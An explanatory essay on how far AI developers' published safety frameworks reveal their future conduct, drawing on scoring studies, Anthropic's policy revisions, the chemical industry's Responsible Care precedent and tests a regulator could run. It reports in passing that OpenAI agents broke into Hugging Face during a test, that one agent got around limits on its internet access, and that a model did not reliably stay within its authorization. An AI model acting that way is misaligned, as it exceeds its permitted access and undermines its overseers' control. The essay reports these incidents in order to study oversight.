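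At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to write safety frameworks. This was the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see that a document is missing and a company can hardly blame bad luck for not writing one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies had kept the promise and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Most of the promises inside the frameworks are much harder to check.

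### Three clauses and who can check them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one of the more detailed frameworks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and includes a threshold for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

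Outsiders can see Anthropic's announcement about this threshold, but very little of the evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes one filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold and a second, on 10 November, in which it said it had. Anthropic based the second statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's overall rate of progress. Outsiders could not easily have shown that either was false.

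Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include test results for the models it covers, an assessment of the remaining risk, and any important ways the company's practice has departed from the previous report. A missing report would be easy to notice, but an embarrassing omission within a report would be harder to spot because Anthropic may remove commercially sensitive or dangerous details. It promises to disclose each redaction, so readers know where something is missing. Unlike receivers in the urn experiment, though, they can't treat every gap as a bad sign, because some gaps protect trade secrets or public safety.

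Anthropic must have an outside expert review the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer gets a nearly complete copy and can publish criticisms. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, decide whether the redactions are that extensive. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI-research threshold. In November, the company said that it had met this threshold but that its newest model had not, and the policy's wording leaves unclear whether that makes a review compulsory. The Trust can also require a review of any report, though that review may be private.

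The clause on delay applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic then promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Outsiders can see when a model comes out, but they usually can't see when its training started or what Anthropic believes about its competitors. If the company carried on anyway, it could say it had come to doubt its lead. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies.

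| Promise | Can outsiders see the conduct? | Could they trace a breach? | Who decides whether the promise applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the AI-research threshold | They see the announcement but not the data | Very unlikely | Anthropic |
| Publish a Risk Report every 3–6 months | Yes, apart from redactions | Yes if it is late, much less easily if it is incomplete | Nobody, since the calendar does |
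| Get an outside review of some reports | Yes, if the review is public | Only if they can tell that a review was due | Anthropic's executives, board or Trust |
| Delay while in the lead | They see release dates | Very unlikely | Anthropic |

Anthropic can also rewrite any of these clauses. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. The public therefore learns about a rewrite but may get no warning, and no outsider has to agree. Anthropic lists five versions that took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

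### Scoring the words

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework got 0% if it didn't mention the practice and up to 100% if it described the practice in exemplary detail. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores.

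| | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Score if one company adopted every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the researchers expected a young industry to fall short of nuclear power. The last column is more informative because it includes only promises that at least one AI company has already made. A company that copied the best clause on every subject would score three times the median.

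Two developers revised their frameworks during the study, and some of their promises became weaker.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | Committed to it | "May" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI: telling law enforcement | Would notify them immediately | "May notify" them |
| Google DeepMind: faster AI research | Gave an example of twice the 2020–2024 rate | Faster than "historical rates" |
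| Google DeepMind: its argument that a model is safe | "Will be updated" after further tests | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Named three councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

Neither company clearly explained these changes. Some may have been sensible corrections, and the companies' internal practices may not have changed. But without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell a correction from a retreat. In the Munich trust game, people who wrote "I will" cooperated much less often than people who wrote "I promise". A change from "will" to "may" within one company's framework seems to deserve at least as much attention.

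A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out, and the timing looks awkward. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, despite a commitment to share them. Withholding the results was a visible breach, but dropping the thresholds was not, because xAI had never adopted the draft as its final policy.

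The study also found that companies outside the five leading developers wrote some of the strongest clauses, with the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, or that companies outside the leading group can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation fits the breach-cost model well. A developer that never expects to build a model that reaches a threshold gives up almost nothing by promising to stop there. A strict clause is therefore more informative when it comes from a company that is likely to reach the threshold soon.

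The scores don't directly measure conduct. A developer would score well with an excellent framework that it ignored, and badly with a vague framework even if its engineers were careful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. Their criteria also test whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. They disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

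### Looking for deeds

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores sixteen companies on eight commitments they signed with the White House in 2023 and 2024, covering subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

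The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that would let a thief run a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. This makes the result on model weights particularly hard to interpret, because a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in detail. Some low-scoring companies also develop few models of their own. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while OpenAI had almost a year and a half.

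Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The wording was vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance. The researchers recommend that signatories publish a report after six months, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The second answer would help to show whether the promise changed their behavior. OpenAI may have scored 83% mostly by doing things it already planned to do, and a study that covers only signatories can't show how much difference the promise made.

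### When keeping the promise became expensive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) says the old policy included a commitment to pause development if the company couldn't provide the necessary safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and its current promise to delay applies only while it believes it is well ahead of its competitors.

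Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for changing its policy. First, its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged the highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". The new policy adds that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

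Anthropic could have nominally kept its old promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit and announced that it was changing the promise. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long explanation with the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi was more critical, describing the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as "basically giving up on hard commitments".

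The breach-cost model allowed a firm only to keep its promise or break it, but this episode shows that a firm may also rewrite the promise in time to avoid a breach. It will do so if it loses less that way than by keeping or breaking the promise. In the earlier example of a public promise, the breach cost was 0.6 and the prize was 0.8, so credibility was 75%. If the embarrassment of rewriting the promise amounts to only 0.2, a regulator who understands this should put the chance that the firm will honour the original promise at 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. A heavy penalty for breaking a promise adds little credibility if the firm can withdraw the promise with little embarrassment.

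It is hard to tell from this how sincere Anthropic was in 2023. In May 2025, it introduced the safeguards its policy required against chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls a reasonable cost. It gave up the pledge to pause when it expected the next requirements to be much more expensive or impossible to meet. A sincere company that had underestimated the difficulty might have done the same, as might one that had always planned to keep only the easy promises. The old policy already had a clause, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, that let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

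Anthropic replaced some of its requirements with goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method that worked at least as well as its bounty programme for outsiders at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bounties between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. But it specified a task, a standard and a date, which gives outsiders more to question than a binding promise to act responsibly would.

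Reuters reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at "Critical", the top level of the company's own scale for cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, and two days later it began giving selected customers access. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

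The threshold seems to have affected OpenAI's behavior, because the company restricted the model. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the restrictions satisfied the framework. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier version of the framework in which OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Such a clause lets the company release a model at the highest risk level without clearly breaking its promise.

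### Restraint that nobody had promised

Several of the most expensive decisions of 2026 don't appear to have followed from a published threshold. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorization.

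Anthropic delayed a model without being prompted by an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company first wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

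A regulator could learn something from these decisions, but she shouldn't count them as promises kept. Giving up six weeks of training is a sunk cost, so it may reveal something about the company's type but doesn't make rushing the next model more expensive. It also doesn't show what the company would do if a published clause required a pause at a worse moment.

It is also difficult for outsiders to check how much a company loses by delaying. They need the original date to measure the delay, and the company often knows that date before anyone else does. Anthropic announced its delay shortly before its planned share sale, when it had an unusually large audience to impress. Investors might have welcomed the extra care or worried about the lost time, so it isn't clear which way the sale would have biased the announcement.

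Other evidence from the same month suggests that Anthropic was speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The delay and the acceleration can both be real, but a regulator who heard only about the delay would probably form a misleading impression of the company's pace.

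### Letting outsiders in

METR's researchers could form their own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of what they published. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up. The review therefore showed Anthropic's conduct mainly to METR, and everyone else had to rely on METR's judgment.

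In September 2026, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Such an evaluator could see when training started or whether staff had ignored a failed test, which outsiders can't learn from a framework. Her presence would raise q, the chance of being caught, more than another press release would, but only if she can report what she finds to someone who can act on it.

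On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Since all six companies signed, a regulator can't use their signatures to tell them apart. The accord does improve on the 2023 commitments, which came with no monitoring, by calling for an auditor. If the companies give their auditors very different amounts of access, those differences may be more informative than the signatures.

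### What a breach costs in law

Some of these promises now carry legal penalties. The table covers three laws that deal with safety frameworks.

| | Who gets the framework | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |
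| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office, if the developer signs the code of practice | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This rule addresses unexplained edits like those xAI and Google DeepMind made. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework.

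The maximum fine is small for a large company. If 1 in the breach-cost model stands for $10 million, a $1 million fine would add 0.1 to the penalty for being caught. With a 50% chance of being caught, the breach cost would rise from 0.6 to 0.65 and credibility from 75% to 81%. A long delay would probably cost a leading AI developer far more than $10 million, in which case the fine would matter even less. An investigation could still hurt the developer in other ways, such as by producing evidence of a breach that customers and investors would otherwise not see.

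European fines could be much larger. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must give the AI Office a framework. An official who can demand information and fine a company may have more reason to rely on a document she received privately than on one the company published. But the fine is for breaching the Act, and a developer that departed from its framework could argue that it had met its legal duties in another way.

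A fine for breaking one's own framework also gives a developer a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will stop training" risks a penalty that it could avoid by writing "we may consider stopping". Lawmakers can limit this by specifying what a framework must cover, but specifying how firm each promise must be is harder.

Developers can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. Anthropic says in its policy that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. Stelling and colleagues judged the policy more comprehensive than the compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025. Nathan Calvin, in criticisms listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, charges that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its better-known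 policy, California might therefore be unable to fine it for failing to follow its framework. The ban on misleading statements could still apply if the company had misrepresented how it managed catastrophic risk.

For a company selling shares, prospectus law may matter more than any of these. American investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be careful when it told them it had met its AI-research threshold. The law gives the company less reason to explain how it measured this, as long as what it discloses isn't misleading.

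Amodei has since proposed a law that would go beyond fines and, according to Mathur, let regulators block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable. A developer for whom delay is very expensive might pay a fine and launch anyway, but it couldn't pay to lift a block. How often regulators used this power would depend on how much they had to prove first. Calvin criticized an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic, saying it would override parts of state law and make it very difficult for the federal government to block a model.

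## How a regulator could test what a safety framework reveals

A regulator can read a safety framework to check that it covers the right subjects. It is harder to find out whether firms that promise to delay a launch after a failed test are more likely to do so than firms that promise nothing. Existing proposals help mostly with the first task. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, grouped under effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Its "credibility" criterion concerns the evidence behind a framework's thresholds and safeguards, not the chance that the firm will keep its word. Stelling and colleagues list several similar efforts, including the AI Safety Index, which applies 33 indicators across six areas of company practice, and a 2024 paper by Titus with nine broad criteria such as clarity and robustness.

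A reader who grades a firm on adherence is forecasting its conduct, and someone has to check that forecast against what the firm does. The five tests below are proposed ways to do this. They draw on the models and experiments described earlier, and regulators would need to try them out before relying on them.

### Prediction and cause

A regulator deciding which firms to inspect needs to know only whether a clause predicts conduct. The likelihood ratio measures this, whatever the reason for the link. To decide whether to make every firm adopt the clause, she needs a causal comparison that tests whether adopting it changes conduct.

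In an invented example, twelve firms have just failed a safety test. Six had published a clause promising to delay the launch if this happened, and five of them do delay. Of the six without the clause, three delay. These outcomes fit two explanations. Perhaps careful firms are more likely to publish such a clause, and all five would have delayed anyway. The regulator could then use the clause to choose which firms to inspect, but she would gain nothing by imposing it on the other six. Or perhaps the two groups started out alike, so that three of the committed firms would have delayed anyway and the clause led two more to delay. In that case, imposing it on the other six might bring two more delays.

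A law that makes every firm publish the clause removes the selection effect, but the clause may still bind firms, as the oath did advisers in Lyon when all of them swore it. To measure how much, the regulator could introduce the rule in two stages, choose by lottery which firms go first, and compare the two groups' conduct before the second stage begins. If she only compared conduct before and after the law, she might credit the law with an improvement that was already under way.

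### A precedent from the chemical industry

Chemical companies have already tested a public pledge over many years. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the decade to 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices, which every member had to adopt.

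The codes prescribed practices but not results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose its own target and could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

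King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical firms. They could do this because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government, regardless of membership. They used 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

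Firms that polluted more than their size and sector would predict were more likely to join. A rough calculation from the published correlation makes members about 0.2 standard deviations dirtier than non-members, so an outsider who took membership as a sign of a clean firm would have been slightly wrong. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms had the most to gain from the programme's advice and from the cover it gave them. (They also note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully.)

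Joining doesn't seem to have made firms cleaner either. After 1990, the yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. Members also fell behind relative to their sectors, though this was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm only with its own record. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left partway through, so it could easily have missed an effect in either direction.

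Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought these results left the question open, because firms had chosen whether to join. Some might have joined for help because they found pollution hard to reduce, which would make the programme look worse than it was, while others might have been about to clean up anyway, which would make it look better. A whole firm joins, but each plant pollutes separately, so they used pressure on a firm's other plants to help separate the effect of joining from the reasons for it. In an example from their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow into the programme without directly changing what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it cheaper to clean up the next.

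*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) uses the same general approach as *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013). Other researchers later examined what happened when outside certification became compulsory in 2005, in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018).

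| Study | Plants | What changed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | The owner joined | Toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | The owner joined | 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 fewer with a different method |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | Certification became compulsory | No discernible effect on emissions |
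| Li, Khanna and Vidovic | 1,136 | Certification became compulsory | No significant effect on accidents |

The working paper, which used fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution intensity in most of its analyses and an increase of 7–9% in a few. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version of the paper found an average benefit. The result on accidents went in the opposite direction. Firms may have tried harder to prevent accidents because one disaster can damage the whole industry's reputation, as Bhopal did. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began. Members thus seem to have gained from the pledge even though they were not cutting pollution faster, much as publicity in the breach-cost model can raise the prize more than the breach cost.

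The industry accepted some of the criticism. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its reply that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with third-party verification. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The certification results give some reason to doubt that the checks are enough on their own. Much may depend on whether auditors examine a firm's procedures or its emissions.

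King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, whose industry body inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. They also point out that a lack of data would have made their own study almost impossible in many industries. To repeat the study, an AI regulator would first need a record of what firms do, including firms that have promised nothing.

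### What each test needs

| Test | Records needed | Strong signal | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Conduct of firms with and without a clause | A ratio of 3 or more that chance is unlikely to explain | A ratio below about 1.5 |
| Forecasting | Predictions by people who have and haven't read the framework, and the outcomes | Readers predict clearly better | Readers predict no better, or worse |
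| Public against confidential | Internal rules, decision records and signed answers | The firm's own rules are as strict as its public ones | Insiders can waive what the public text promises |
| Revision | Every dated version, and the dates of test results | Clauses survive as thresholds approach | Clauses weaken shortly before they would bind |
| Cost | The gain from a breach, the chance of detection and the penalties | A breach would lose money for every firm | A breach would pay even after the penalty |

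The cut-offs for the likelihood ratio are a matter of judgment. If a firm initially has a 50% chance of complying, a ratio of 3 raises that chance to 75%, while a ratio of 1.5 raises it only to 60%.

### Comparing firms with and without a clause

Five of the eight invented firms that delayed had published the clause, compared with one of the four that launched. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.625 ÷ 0.25 = 2.5. The odds of delay were 2 to 1 across all twelve firms and 5 to 1 among those with the clause.

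But twelve firms are too few to rely on. If the clause were unrelated to conduct, at least five of the eight delays would fall among the six committed firms 27% of the time by chance (one-sided exact test, p = 0.27). The ratio would have been 1.4 if one fewer committed firm had delayed, and would have had no upper limit if all six had. The same proportions among 36 firms would give p = 0.04, but Stelling and colleagues found only twelve companies with frameworks to score.

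The regulator can get more observations by counting each clause separately at each product release. Wang and colleagues got 480 company-question pairs in a similar way, but only from firms that had signed the White House commitments. The regulator's test also needs firms that haven't made the promise. For example, if a clause promises test results on the day of a release, the regulator has to check whether firms without that clause also published theirs on release day.

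Suppose that she follows three clauses through two releases at each of the twelve firms, and that for simplicity a firm has either all three clauses or none. She now has 72 observations. They are not 72 independent pieces of evidence, though, because a firm with a strong safety team will tend to do well on all six of its own. Statisticians allow for this kind of clustering with a formula:

effective number = number of observations ÷ (1 + (observations per firm − 1) × correlation within a firm)

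If the correlation is 0.4, the effective number is 72 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 24.

| How the regulator counts | Complied, with the clause | Complied, without it | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm once | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.27 |
| All 72 observations, as if independent | 30 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 0.003 |
| All 72, allowing for clustering | Equivalent to 10 of 12 | Equivalent to 6 of 12 | 0.10 |

The ratio is 2.5 in every row. Counting clauses and releases gives stronger evidence than counting firms, but much weaker evidence than the second row suggests. If each firm either kept all its promises or broke them all, the correlation would be 1, and the regulator would in effect have only twelve observations. When firms have some clauses but not others, she can also compare promised and unpromised conduct within the same firm. This controls for how careful each firm is in general, but it helps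 her judge which kinds of clause to believe rather than which firms, which she may have wanted to know.

A firm can most easily game this test by promising things it was going to do anyway. The regulator should therefore choose the conduct she will measure before she sees any results, and count only occasions when the firm would have had to give something up to keep the clause. For example, a firm that promised to stop at a threshold hasn't yet kept that promise if it has never reached the threshold.

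She should also look separately at firms with good and bad records, because an average ratio for the whole industry could hide differences between them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for firms that monitor themselves and report their own violations. On average, facilities that committed to do so had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, but the evidence for this was strong only among facilities with clean records. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) similarly found that firms with poor records were less likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves.

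### Asking forecasters

A clause may predict a firm's conduct and still add no information, if everyone already knew the firm was careful. To measure what the whole framework adds, the regulator can give a group of outside forecasters the same file on each firm, covering its record, finances and press coverage, and also give the framework to a randomly chosen half. All the forecasters then estimate the chances of the same events, such as the firm publishing its safety tests before its next launch.

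A regulator could score the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the forecasters who haven't read the frameworks know only that eight of the twelve invented firms will delay, so they give each firm a 67% chance of delaying and score 0.222. Forecasters who have read the frameworks give the true rates, 83% for firms with the clause and 50% for the others, and score 0.194. So even perfect use of a clause with a ratio of 2.5 reduces the error by only an eighth.

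Reading the frameworks can also make forecasts worse. If all twelve firms publish an impressive clause, a reader might raise the forecast to 90% for each. If only eight still delay, the reader's score is 0.277, and forecasters who never saw the frameworks do better than those who did. The experiments by Augenblick and colleagues on weak evidence suggest that this could easily happen.

Professional forecasters may already have read the best-known frameworks, so the test will work better with a new or heavily revised one. One group can forecast just before the framework is published and again just after reading it, while a second group forecasts both times without seeing it. A firm could improve its result by filling the document with safe promises, such as publishing its next report in a particular month. To prevent this, the regulator should write the questions before she sees the framework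 and include some about decisions that are expensive for the firm. Those decisions are rare, so it may take years to collect enough of them.

### Comparing public text with confidential answers

A published framework may leave out exceptions that the firm's internal policy allows. For example, a firm might publicly promise to delay a launch after a failed test, while its internal policy lets a vice-president waive the delay if a customer's contract sets a delivery date. The firm would then be least likely to keep its promise when a delay would be expensive.

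To check whether a firm's confidential rules match its public framework, an inspector takes each public clause and asks for the internal rule that puts it into effect, the record of its last use and the names of those who can waive it. A senior officer also answers written questions, with a penalty for false statements. Two people who don't work for the firm then judge whether the confidential version of each clause is as strict as the public one. These checks are useful because a respectable public rule can hide uninformative communication, as it did for some senders in the urn experiment by Fréchette and colleagues.

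Versions of a commitment can differ without bad faith. Internal rules may be longer because they contain security details. A firm that sincerely intends to deliver may write "we will" for its customers but "we expect to" under threat of a penalty, just because its lawyers are cautious. The regulator should still rely on "we expect to".

A firm that expects this inspection can copy its public framework into its internal policy and then make the real decisions in conversation. Records of past decisions are therefore more useful than policies, particularly records of launches that somebody wanted to delay. The inspector can also include a few questions whose answers she already knows. A firm that distorts its answers to those has probably distorted others, although a firm that guesses which questions they are can pass by answering them truthfully.

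### Watching for late revisions

If firms tend to weaken clauses as their models approach a threshold, a clause that is still far from binding carries little information about what will happen later.

The regulator needs every dated version of each framework, and the dates on which the firm's own tests showed a threshold approaching. Raters who don't know the dates score each clause before and after a revision, perhaps giving 2 for "will", 1 for "intends to" and 0 for "may". The regulator then compares score changes in the six months before a clause would bind with changes in other six-month periods. Suppose firms weakened four of ten clauses that were about to bind (40%) and three of thirty others (10%). The p-value for that difference is about 0.05, without adjusting for clauses that come from the same firm.

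Honest firms may show some of this pattern too. Engineers often don't discover that a threshold makes no sense until they have to apply it, so their corrections will also tend to come late. A regulator can check whether the firm announced the change before it had the test result, and whether the new clause would burden the firm about as much as the old one. Stelling and colleagues note that an explicit limit on acceptable risk makes any weakening easier to see, because readers have a fixed point for comparison.

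A firm that knew about the test could weaken its clauses years ahead or write them vaguely from the start. It could also redefine "fail" in a separate testing manual without changing the framework, so the regulator has to track the manual too. Some clauses can weaken without anyone editing them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if every company becomes a little less careful, each can still claim to meet its own standard.

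### Working out whether a breach would pay

Suppose keeping a clause would delay a launch by a month and cost the firm $50 million in profit. The maximum fine under California's law is $1 million per violation. If the firm has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine for one violation is $0.5 million, or 1% of the profit it protects by breaking the clause. Breaking the clause becomes unprofitable only if the firm would expect to lose another $99 million if caught, through lost customers, lawsuits or departing staff. The regulator can ask whether a loss of that size is plausible.

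She can estimate the gain from the firm's internal sales forecasts, preferably ones made before anyone mentioned a delay. The chance of detection is harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of the breaches that went unnoticed. She can borrow a method biologists use to count wild animals and send two inspectors who work independently. Suppose one finds ten breaches and the other finds eight, with four on both lists. The second inspector has found four of the first one's ten, so her chance of finding any given breach is about 40%, and there are probably about 20 breaches in all. Both inspectors will tend to find the obvious breaches, so the true chance is probably lower.

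In the formula for the breach cost, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect on the outside penalty as doubling the fine. In practice, raising the chance of detection may work better. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky reports Short and Toffel's finding that regulators' monitoring did more than the threat of sanctions to make firms follow through on promises to police themselves.

The result is strong if even the firm with the least to lose would lose money by breaching, since Li found that when penalties are hidden, only measures that improve this worst case help. A weak result shows that the regulator is relying on the managers' character, or on a reputation she hasn't managed to measure. It doesn't prove that firms will cheat, because some managers keep their word at a loss, as many participants in the trust games did.

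Firms have a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by breaking a promise. If a firm claims it would lose $100 million, the regulator could ask it to back the claim with a $20 million deposit, which it would forfeit if it broke the promise. A firm that means to keep the promise loses only the interest on the deposit. A firm that refuses may just be short of cash, but its refusal gives the regulator a reason to look more closely.

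### Proposals for costlier signals

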